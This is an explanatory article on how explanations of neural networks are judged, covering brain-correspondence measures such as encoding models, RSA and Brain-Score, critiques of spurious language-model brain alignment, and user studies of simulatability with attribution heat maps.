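# Should explanations of artificial neural networks be judged by their match to the brain or by whether people can use them?

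## What are the two standards for a good explanation of a neural network?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. They label photographs, transcribe speech and run chatbots, and neuroscientists also use them as models of the brain. The rules by which a network turns an input into an output come from training, not from programmers. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in small steps until the outputs are good. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, engineers understand the mathematics of the trained network exactly but do not know why it leads to the behavior they observe. Interpretability researchers try to close that gap with explanations, such as a label for one part of a network or a map of the pixels that mattered to its output.

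Researchers judge explanations of neural networks by two standards, brain correspondence and explicability to users. Many neuroscientists use brain correspondence, counting a network, or a part of one, as interpretable when it matches brain areas, brain processes or recorded brain activity. AI researchers more often look for explicability to users, meaning that an explanation lets a person predict, check or use what the network does. A network could meet the first standard without meeting the second. For example, it might closely match recordings from the visual parts of the brain but not help an engineer find out why it mislabels X-rays.

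### Units, features and recordings

Take ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Engineers usually train it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to give each picture one of 1,000 labels. Its smallest working part is the unit. A unit receives numbers x₁ to xₙ from earlier in the network, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

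a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activity. In ResNet-50, f mostly just replaces negative numbers with zero. AI researchers often call units "neurons", after the brain cells that inspired them.

The units form layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the activity of the layer before it, and the last layer gives a score for every label. A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces across that layer. In a layer near the end of ResNet-50, the representation of a photograph of a beagle is a list of 2,048 numbers, one for each unit.

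A feature is a property of the input that part of the network responds to, such as a curved edge or fur. That part can be a single unit or a direction, which is a fixed weighted mixture of many units. A direction can track fur even when no single unit does. A basis is the set of directions a researcher uses to describe a layer, and single units are the obvious basis to try.

For some years, most of the field thought individual units were the wrong basis for explanations, because some units seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example was a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild the original activity closely while keeping most features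 at zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing a person can name.

Researchers now dispute whether networks need this treatment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the units of a language model give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames faulty network designs and weak tools for the early difficulty in reading units. Almost no unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, was readable when Cammarata first studied it, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that units in language models made two unrelated contributions to the output at once in about 1 percent of sampled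 cases or fewer.

Even if people could name every unit, an explanation would still not be short, because they would have a great many names to hold in mind. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units a language model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its predictions to stay almost the same. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many units as the smallest.

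An attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to a single output. For a photograph, the scores make a heat map. One simple version covers a patch of the photograph with gray, records how far the network's score for "beagle" drops, and repeats this across the whole image.

Researchers can also measure patterns of activity in brains, but much less completely than in artificial networks. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after nearby neurons have been active. It covers the whole brain, but its smallest unit, the voxel, is a block of tissue containing many thousands of neurons, so it can't distinguish individual cells. Electrodes inside the brain pick up the electrical spikes of one neuron or a few neighboring ones, and researchers count the spikes per second. Electrodes give much finer detail than fMRI, but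 they require surgery and reach few sites, so much of the work uses monkeys. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks* reviews a well-known experiment in which Yamins and colleagues implanted arrays of electrodes in rhesus macaques. They recorded from V1 and V4, which handle earlier stages of vision, and from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which supports object recognition.

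A researcher can show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then compare the two sets of patterns that result. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. They point out that such a comparison can validate one system as a model of another, and this is the use that matters for brain correspondence.

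### Two meanings of "interpretable"

In *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) observe that researchers routinely call artificial networks black boxes, even though they have full access to every component, which nobody has for a brain. They attribute this partly to different fields using the word "interpretability" differently. In AI, researchers try to find out how a model's components contribute to its output. In neuroscience, interpretability requires an explicit alignment between those components and neuroscientific constructs, such as brain areas, recurrence (activity looping back through a circuit) or top-down feedback (later stages of processing influencing earlier ones).

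Suppose an engineer shows that a group of units in ResNet-50 responds to floppy ears, and that deleting the group ruins the network's performance on beagles. That is a good explanation in the AI sense. A neuroscientist who wants to use ResNet-50 as a hypothesis about vision learns little from it, because nothing yet connects those units to cells or a region in a brain.

Researchers can use the same tools under either standard. Kar and colleagues mention feature visualization, which finds the stimulus that activates a feature most strongly, and feature attribution, which here means scoring how much the network's internal features, rather than the input pixels, contribute to the output. The standards differ in what a researcher needs to know after using the tools.

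Kar and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists can pursue their kind of interpretability in parallel with the efforts in AI and independently of them, and that certain features will remain uninterpretable to neuroscientists without appropriate brain alignment. The first conclusion concerns how the two fields can organize their work, and it leaves open whether progress by one standard tends to bring progress by the other. The second follows almost directly from defining interpretability as requiring alignment with the brain. Under that definition, a feature without alignment is uninterpretable even if an engineer can describe plainly what it does. How much this matters in practice depends on how many such features there are.

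Kar later helped to measure that. Most comparisons use a network's activity to predict the responses of recorded neurons. *Reverse Predictivity*, by Sabine Muzellec and Kar, instead uses neurons in macaque IT to predict each unit of the network. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the study used 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, and 300 more that showed the objects as outlines, drawings and the like. Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict.

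Prediction between monkeys worked equally well in both directions, which suggests that the poor prediction of units from neurons was not simply due to recording too few neurons. The neurons all came from IT, though, so a unit with no counterpart there could still have one in another part of the brain. Even so, the result supports the 2022 warning that a network can model IT well and still contain many parts that a neuroscientist cannot match to anything in IT.

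Kar and colleagues assign one meaning to each field, but this division has always been rough. According to *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, neuroscientists increasingly rank models by how well they predict recordings, while machine-learning researchers increasingly use tools from neuroscience to look for causal mechanisms. Earlier interpretability work in AI tied outputs to inputs, for example to find out why a system denied a loan to one person and not to another. Newer work, called mechanistic interpretability, traces relationships between the parts inside the network.

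Some brain modelers accept more than one way for a model to be understandable. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) says a brain model may be understandable because its components map onto biological parts or onto information-processing computations, or because it offers "cognitively friendly abstractions". Cognitive scientists want a model's parts to match constructs such as working memory, but *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) reports that the layers and activation patterns of today's large models do not map cleanly onto these constructs. It is therefore safer to define each standard by the purpose it serves than by the profession of the people who use it.

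### A network, a feature, a method

Disagreements about interpretability are often hard to follow because one researcher may be judging a whole network, another a single feature, and a third a method for producing explanations. Both standards apply to all three, and ResNet-50 can serve as the example throughout.

A whole network corresponds to the brain if its layers together account for recorded brain activity. The best-known test of this is Brain-Score, a public ranking of models. According to *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping*, Brain-Score compares image classifiers with the firing rates of neurons in four areas of the primate visual cortex (V1, V2, V4 and IT). It separately scores how closely a network's answers resemble the animal's, so ResNet-50 can score well for its internal activity, its behavior, or both.

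Under the standard of explicability to users, a network is good if people can predict its labels, including its mistakes, or understand its inner parts. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people understood the inner parts of nine vision models. They used psychophysical experiments, which measure people's responses to controlled stimuli, and found that greater scale alone had not made the models easier to understand.

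Applying the same standards to one feature can lead to a different verdict. ResNet-50 contains units that respond more to faces than to anything else, and the human brain also contains such a region, the fusiform face area. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) tested whether the two match. They showed 35 trained networks, including ResNet-50, the pictures that neuroscientists use to locate face-selective regions in a person's brain, and marked the units that responded more to faces than to every other category. Then they compared the average response of those units with fMRI responses in the fusiform face area across 515 natural photographs that eight people had viewed in the scanner.

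Responses in the fusiform face area had a median correlation of 0.98 between people after correction for noise. The best network fell 0.32 short of that human level. Several brain regions with other specialties resembled the fusiform face area more closely than the networks' face units typically did.

The finding about the feature did not hold for the network as a whole. A weighted combination of all the units in a layer can predict activity in the fusiform face area, and when Dipani and Ratan Murty removed the face units, the prediction became only slightly less accurate. Information about what the brain region does was spread across the layer, mostly outside the units that seemed to be its counterpart. A researcher who says that ResNet-50 "matches the face area" should therefore specify whether they mean the layer or the face units.

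Judging the same unit by its explicability to users requires people but no scanner. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, show a person a visualization of a feature and maps of the image regions important to it, then ask where the feature will activate in a new image. A face unit might do well on such a test and still match the brain poorly. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that the networks' face units exaggerate the difference between human and animal faces, so a person who knew only the label "face" would probably overestimate a unit's response to a picture of a cat. "Human face" would be a better label for users, but it would not improve the unit's match to the fusiform face area.

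A method for producing explanations is harder to judge, because its score also depends on the network being explained. Suppose an attribution method produces a heat map for the label ResNet-50 gives a photograph of a beagle on a lawn, and the map highlights the grass. To apply the user standard, a researcher could show such maps to one group of people but not to another, then test which group better predicts how the network labels photographs of beagles indoors.

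To apply brain correspondence, the researcher would test whether the map's scores help predict brain activity in people looking at the photograph. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) takes this approach with language models, comparing several attribution methods across brain regions. It defends the approach by arguing that studies with human judges are hard to run and suffer from confirmation bias, the habit of favoring what one already believes. The approach relies on a hypothesis, which the study credits to Kar and colleagues, that an explanation's match with the brain can be used to measure how well it fits human thinking.

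But if ResNet-50 does rely on the grass while human viewers attend to the dog, a wrong heat map that highlights the dog may match their brain activity better than a correct one. The correct map is more faithful, meaning that it describes more accurately what the network computes. Neither standard measures faithfulness directly, because brain recordings contain no information about the network's computation, and people can sometimes predict a network's outputs well from a mistaken account of how it produces them.

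## How is correspondence with the brain measured, and what does a high score show?

Researchers usually measure brain correspondence with an encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's activity on the same inputs. The network's brain score is the correlation between the predictions and the recordings on inputs not used to fit the regression.

### From photographs to a brain score

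Suppose a researcher wants to compare a late layer of ResNet-50 with someone's visual cortex. The person looks at 1,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner, and the researcher runs the same photographs through the network. For each photograph, the researcher records the response of every voxel and the activity of the layer's 2,048 units. The researcher sets 200 photographs aside and fits the regression on the other 800.

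The fit treats each voxel separately. It gives every unit a weight, so that the weighted sum of the units' activity comes close to the voxel's response. With 2,048 weights and only 800 photographs, an ordinary regression could reproduce all 800 responses exactly, noise included, and would then do badly on new photographs. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalizing large weights. It chooses the weights w that minimize

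Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the voxel's response to photograph i, xᵢ is the list of unit activities for that photograph, and xᵢ·w is their weighted sum. The first part of the formula is the prediction error, and the second part grows with the size of the weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researcher picks it by trying several values on part of the 800 photographs. If X is the table of unit activities, with one row per photograph, and I is the identity matrix, the best weights are

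w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The predictions would stay the same if someone rotated the layer's activity so that every direction mixed many units.

The researcher then applies the weights to the 200 photographs set aside and correlates the predicted responses with the recorded ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The researcher reports the average or median of the scores for each voxel. Brain-Score, the public ranking of image classifiers, uses a similar method with recordings from electrodes in monkeys. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the score for V4 or IT as the median correlation over recording sites, using responses averaged from 70 to 170 milliseconds.

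Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because the same photograph produces a slightly different response each time. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any model could reach given that noise. If a voxel's raw correlation is 0.30 and its noise ceiling is 0.50, its normalized score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

The share of variance explained is the square of a correlation, so this model explains 9 percent of the variance in the recordings, and the best possible model would explain 25 percent. A score of 0.60 therefore means that the model explains 36 percent of the variance that any model could explain, not 60 percent.

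The normalized score also depends on how the researcher estimates the ceiling. One way is to show a person the same photographs repeatedly and check how well the responses agree. Another is to predict one person's responses from another person's, which usually gives a lower ceiling because brains differ. If the second method put the ceiling at 0.35, the same raw correlation of 0.30 would become 0.86. When the ceiling is very low, even a tiny raw correlation can produce a high score. A voxel with a raw correlation of 0.04 and a ceiling of 0.05 would score 0.80, so many researchers discard voxels with ceilings below some threshold.

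### Comparing similarities instead of fitting weights

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain region without using regression. For every pair of photographs, the researcher calculates how differently the network responds to the two, typically as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. The results go into a table, where the value might be low for two beagles and high for a beagle and a teapot. The researcher makes a second table in the same way from the brain region's responses, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two tables.

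Standard RSA is stricter than regression in that it takes the layer as it is, whereas a regression can give a large weight to the few units that resemble a voxel and almost none to the rest. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared many image networks with human IT and found that fitting improved the match by 124 percent. The networks had useful features, but in different proportions from the brain. Trained networks also accounted for 57 percent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones.

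### Another brain as the yardstick

Researchers still need a threshold for how high a normalized score should be. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should differ from a brain by no more than one brain differs from another. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its behavior from a human's. Feather and colleagues want models to match behavior and also to have internal activity that is indistinguishable from a brain's.

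To run the test, a researcher first chooses a way to measure the distance between two sets of responses, such as regression or RSA. The researcher then calculates the distance between every two animals in the dataset, and between the model and each animal, correcting both for noise. The model passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A researcher who wants to model only one brain region can apply the test to that region alone.

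Feather and colleagues gathered existing results on how closely models match the brain. On common benchmarks for macaque IT and for human fMRI responses to natural images, models reach about 90 percent of the consistency between individuals, and they come similarly close in the mouse visual cortex. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, the best models fall far short. Gaps also remain for hearing, language and the understanding of physical events.

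The 90 percent figure could mean that the models are very good or that the benchmarks are too easy. Feather and colleagues lean toward the benchmarks being too easy in the case of the classic macaque dataset, and recommend moving to harder ones. They accept that a dataset with few neurons, few pictures or noisy measurements can make brains look less alike than they are, which lowers the standard models have to meet. They propose collecting more data and checking whether the agreement between animals keeps rising. The pass rule has a related weakness, because a model passes when the test finds no difference, and a test on a handful of animals will miss many real differences.

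### What language-model scores contained

Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had almost no chance of finding the claim's flaws. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) sets out this principle in discussing comparisons between deep networks and people. The best-documented violation of it involves language models.

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. OpenAI's GPT2-XL did best, and on one dataset accounted for 100 percent of the explainable variance. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, which the team took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even untrained models with random weights scored surprisingly well. Some researchers concluded that the transformer design of these models was itself brain-like.

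In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the three datasets, concentrating on one in which people read short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner. The earlier work had split sentences at random between the fitting and test sets, so a test sentence often had neighbors from its own passage in the fitting set. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A model can use this similarity to predict test responses without representing any language.

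To show how much the choice of split mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline that did not use the words at all. It gave similar numbers to neighboring sentences in a passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. With the random split, this baseline outscored GPT2-XL. If researchers hold out whole passages instead, the baseline cannot predict anything, because its numbers for a new passage are unrelated to its numbers for the old ones.

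Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages for testing and looked for the simplest features that could predict brain activity as well as GPT2-XL. They used the number of words in each sentence, the sentence's position in its passage, and static word embeddings. A static word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning and stays the same in every context, so "mouse" has the same embedding whether the text is about rodents or computers.

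They measured overlap by checking how much variance GPT2-XL explains beyond what the simple features explain. Suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 4 percent of the variance, the simple features also explain 4 percent, and the two together explain 4.5 percent. GPT2-XL adds only 0.5 points, so the simple features account for the other 3.5 of its 4 points, or 87.5 percent. In the real data, the simple features accounted for about 81 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 90 percent in the other. GPT2-XL explained only about 3 percent of the raw variance in the recordings.

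Sentence length and position alone accounted for 98 percent of the variance that the untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and all of it in the other. Feghhi and colleagues attribute this to the network's design. One of its functions produces outputs that are positive on average, even with random weights, so summing them over a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The network also adds a code for each word's position to its input. An untrained network therefore represents length and position without having learned anything about language.

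Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, followed this up in *Nature Communications* with *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They tested more than 40 models and fully analyzed all three datasets. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance the simpler baselines accounted for.

| Dataset | Baseline with no words, random split | Simple features, whole passages, sentences or stories held out | Where GPT2-XL added to the simple features |
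|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages (fMRI, 10 people) | over 80% | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels |
| Single sentences (electrodes, 5 people) | over 50% | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories (fMRI, 5 people) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | no brain regions |

For the passages, the simple features were position, number of words and static embeddings. For the other two datasets, Hadidi and colleagues left out the embeddings because they did not improve the predictions. The percentage in the last row deserves little weight because GPT2-XL explained almost nothing in the story data once whole stories were held out, and small changes in such a small amount can change the percentage a lot.

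The random split also changed which models looked best. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, next-word prediction performance no longer correlated with brain scores among models that use context. The correlation appeared only when static embeddings, which do worse on both measures, were included. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best with the random split, and the middle layers scored best without it.

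Rankings also depend on how researchers summarize a model's activity over a sentence when the scanner records only one response per sentence. Many use the activity at the last word or punctuation mark. In the passage data, this method gave models that process text only from left to right a significant advantage in 51 percent of comparisons with models that also use later words. With the better alternatives, such as averaging over the sentence, the figure fell below 10 percent.

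These results show that a model could reach most of GPT2-XL's score on these datasets without combining words in context, the ability that made language models interesting as models of the brain. The scores may still partly reflect language processing, because static embeddings carry word meanings and a feature that tracks word position may also track comprehension. In the single-sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence.

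The problem with random splits also affected only part of the field. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had split its data this way. Several studies with longer stories and more data still find that better next-word prediction correlates with higher brain scores.

### Different models with the same score

Even a sound score may not distinguish between models. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. They repeatedly resampled the ten people to calculate how much the top-scoring model's average score varied, and treated any model whose score fell within that range as effectively equal to it.

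For most brain regions, several models tied. The best included V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos; CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; and a model that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions. These models differ in design, training data and purpose, so a high score could not show which of these properties, if any, made a model brain-like.

With ridge regression, the best models matched or exceeded the level at which one person's brain predicted another's. Exceeding that level does not make a model more brain-like than a human brain. Feather and colleagues had anticipated such cases, suggesting that a model may resemble an average brain more closely than any individual's brain does. With RSA, the models did not reach the between-person level.

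Höfling and colleagues added a test based on the relationships between regions. For example, they used one person's activity in V1 to predict another person's activity in each visual region, which gave V1 a profile of strong and weak matches. Each region's profile was distinctive and stable across people. They built the same kind of profile for the models' layers and compared these with the brain regions' profiles.

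Every model fell short of the similarity between people, and V-JEPA 2, which led on ordinary scores, did poorly for most regions. The test makes sense because later visual areas respond to more complex features than V1 does. A layer that predicts all of them equally well is therefore a doubtful account of what V1 does, even though it may be a useful predictor of V1. The Brief's *Why predicting brain activity isn't enough to understand AI vision* (2026) reports similar evidence from Nakamura and colleagues, who found that models with identical prediction scores can capture different aspects of activity in the early visual cortex.

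For language, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used brain recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Models predicted activity in largely similar brain regions across the three languages. But the regions that each layer predicted best hardly shifted with depth, as they should if a model's layers mirrored successive stages of processing in the brain. Contextual embeddings explained some variance that static ones did not, but they did not consistently predict brain activity better. These results partly answer the worry that Hadidi and colleagues' findings apply only to short texts, since the listeners heard an audiobook lasting more than an hour and a half.

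Yang and colleagues also looked for a computation that could explain the scores. They measured how poorly the model predicted each word and how many dimensions each layer effectively used, which indicates how much the layer compresses information. Neither measure rose and fell with the brain scores across layers. They conclude that the scores probably reflect information about words that survives from layer to layer, and that its presence does not show whether models and brains process it in the same way.

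Two 2026 papers by Jia use much stricter controls when testing models against brain recordings of people following films, stories and a podcast. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) compared eight language models with controls such as random features of the same size, the model's own features shifted in time, and text in scrambled order. The real model beat the best control in 67 of 432 combinations of model, dataset, layer and metric.

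An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), also required a model to reproduce the pattern of responses across recording sites, to lose predictive power selectively when Jia removed a particular kind of information, and to match brain recordings nearly as well as they match each other. None of the 146 cases passed. Brain recordings from one session passed the pattern test when compared with those from another, and an artificial signal planted in the data passed every test, so the conditions could be met.

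The zero is less decisive than it seems, because when a model is compared with the best of many noisy controls, one of the controls is likely to do well by luck. The two papers also differ on whether any model beat its controls at simple prediction, though they used different mixes of data. In the earlier one, most prediction tests used magnetic recordings made outside the head, while the 67 successes came from electrodes inside it. The safer conclusion is that language models sometimes predict brain activity better than strong controls do, and that this alone does not identify a computation the models share with the brain.

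### The case for brain scores

Some correlations survive stricter analysis. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether language models match fMRI data merely because they have so many dimensions to fit with. The match remained after Parra reduced the number of dimensions, and it also appeared with new measures of similarity. Brain scores also seem to reflect a real ability, knowledge of linguistic rules. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training and found that brain scores rose more closely with this knowledge than with world knowledge and reasoning, which went on improving.

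Critics also worry that researchers will tune models to the benchmark until the score means nothing. Feather and colleagues reply that this has not happened. Scores have leveled off or fallen on several benchmarks, and the largest gains came from general advances in AI, such as deeper networks and better training methods. Simple tricks have not produced a perfect match. This is good evidence against deliberate gaming, but it does not rule out confounds like sentence length, which can raise a score without anyone intending it.

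In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used a controlled experiment to test which visual features let networks predict activity in macaque IT. They used the classic dataset, whose pictures show objects against unrelated scenes. As Feather and colleagues summarize the claim, the predictions depended disproportionately on the backgrounds. If so, a network could score well on a benchmark of object recognition without recognizing objects the way the brain does.

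Feather and colleagues answer that IT carries information about more than an object's category. If IT neurons respond to the background, a good model of IT should predict that response. They add that researchers should compare the model with predictions made from another animal's brain, not with an assumption about what IT is for.

This is a strong reply about whether the network models IT, but it is weaker as evidence that the network recognizes objects as monkeys do, because a score that combines responses to objects and backgrounds cannot settle that. Researchers could check whether backgrounds contribute as much to the score when one monkey's IT is used to predict another's as when a network is used. If backgrounds contribute far more for the network, the criticism by Malhotra and Bowers would stand.

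### Training a model to lose its match with the brain

All the evidence so far is correlational, and an experiment could show more. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Toneva argues that neuroscientists should treat AI models somewhat as biologists treat fruit flies or mice, as systems they can alter to see what happens. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Merlin and Toneva did this by training language models to predict brain activity poorly and then testing what else the models had lost.

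Merlin and Toneva started from small versions of three well-known models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. They used brain recordings from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show. They gave each model two outputs. One continued the ordinary task of predicting words, which preserved the model's general ability. The other predicted the reader's brain activity. During training, the error signal from this second output adjusted the output itself in the usual way but reached the rest of the model with its sign flipped. The second output therefore got better at extracting information about brain activity, while the rest of the model changed in ways that made that information harder to extract.

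This kind of training could damage a model in ways unrelated to the brain, so Merlin and Toneva trained control models the same way but shuffled the order of the scans so that they no longer corresponded to the text. They compared two models only if they predicted words about equally well and the altered one matched the brain significantly less well. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models for six of the eight readers met these conditions.

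They then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier to predict a property from the model's internal activity, such as a word's part of speech or whether a verb agrees with its subject. They counted a model as better on a dataset only if its advantage over repeated runs was statistically significant.

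Across all the tasks, the models that had lost their match with the brain won significantly less often than the controls. The result was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it was just short of significance on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and inconsistent on the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the match. The losses looked largest for grammar and meaning, but when Merlin and Toneva averaged over all the models and both sets of recordings, no single area of language showed a significant loss.

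They also ran the experiment in reverse, training models to predict brain activity more accurately. These models beat the controls in every setting and the original models, which had received no extra training, in most. Training on a single chapter or a few stories may itself weaken a model, so the comparison with the original models is the better guide to whether brain data improve it.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. Their experiment shows that the information a model uses to match brain activity overlaps with the information it needs for linguistic tasks, which a correlation could not have shown. But the overlap need not involve anything specific to brains. Scans made while someone reads carry information about the text, including which words appeared and how many. A model trained to suppress whatever predicts the scans will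 also suppress some of that information. The control models were trained with shuffled scans, which carry no usable information about the text, so this training gave them nothing comparable to suppress.

The benchmark's grammar tasks include sentence length, one of the simple features that explained GPT2-XL's brain scores. A more demanding control would train models, without brain data, to remove information about sentence length, position and static word meanings. If those models lost as much linguistic ability as the ones trained on real scans, the scans would have added nothing beyond what the text already contained.

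## How is it tested whether people can predict or use a network's reasoning?

To test whether a network can be explained to users, researchers mostly measure simulatability, which is how well someone can predict the network's outputs when given an explanation. They score each prediction against the network's actual output, even when that output is wrong.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

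In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the network's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the network's output and an explanation, then predicts what the network would do with a changed input, such as a beagle on a sofa instead of a lawn. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction to Hase and Bansal (2020). The idea that a useful explanation helps people predict what a model will do is older. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) traces it to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), among others.

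In forward simulation, a heat map shown while people guess the network's output may give the answer away. A map in the shape of a beagle suggests the label "beagle" but doesn't show how the network reached it. Researchers can avoid this by showing explanations only while people are learning about the network and hiding them during the test. Both kinds of simulation concern the network's final output, unlike tests of whether people can tell when a single feature will be active.

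### Why liking an explanation is not enough

Asking people whether an explanation seems clear or whether they trust it would be easier than testing whether they can use it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines plausibility as how coherent and understandable an explanation appears, and separates it from faithfulness and from utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person achieve a goal. An explanation can be plausible just because it matches what the reader already believes.

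*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues on language models' explanations of their own answers. People found these explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with their simulatability, which is how well people can use them to predict the model's answers.

Trust is a weak measure too. In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on a biased set of wolf and husky photographs so that it relied on the background. They asked people, before and after showing them explanations, whether they trusted the classifier. A fall in trust suggests people noticed a problem, but it does not show they could predict the classifier's next mistake.

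Madsen and colleagues warn that people in prediction tests may ignore the explanation and answer from what they know about the world. If a dog classifier is right 95 percent of the time, someone who knows dogs can predict 95 percent of its labels without understanding how the classifier works.

### Heat maps tested on 1,150 people

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) designed a study with these problems in mind. They collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After filtering out uncooperative participants, they analyzed data from about 240 people for each of three tasks.

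The participants worked in eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups each saw heat maps from a different attribution method. Another group saw no explanations. The last group saw control maps, which marked visually striking parts of the image without using the classifier. The control maps tested whether having any map to look at makes people pay more attention.

The experiment had three sessions. In each, people studied five images with the classifier's labels and, in most conditions, the maps. They then saw seven new images without maps and predicted which of two labels the classifier gave each one. They could look back at the training images, so they had less to remember.

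The husky-or-wolf task used a classifier that relied on snow or grass in the background. It misclassified half of the images, so knowing about dogs did not help. The leaf task tested whether explanations could teach a layperson the classifier's strategy for distinguishing two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The fox task tested whether explanations would help people understand ResNet-50's failures on two ImageNet labels that it often confuses, kit fox and red fox. Half of its labels were again wrong.

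Colin and colleagues scored each method by its Utility:

Utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

Grad-CAM builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. In the last husky-or-wolf session, people trained with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1 percent of the classifier's labels, and people trained without explanations correctly predicted 62.9 percent. The Utility for that session is 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34. The table gives the overall scores, which combine the three sessions. An asterisk marks a method that did significantly better than no explanation.

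| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Heat maps helped people with the biased husky-wolf classifier and with the leaf classifier, but the best method depended on the task. Saliency, which scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would affect the output, tied for last among the real methods on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves. Only SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image, helped significantly on both tasks.

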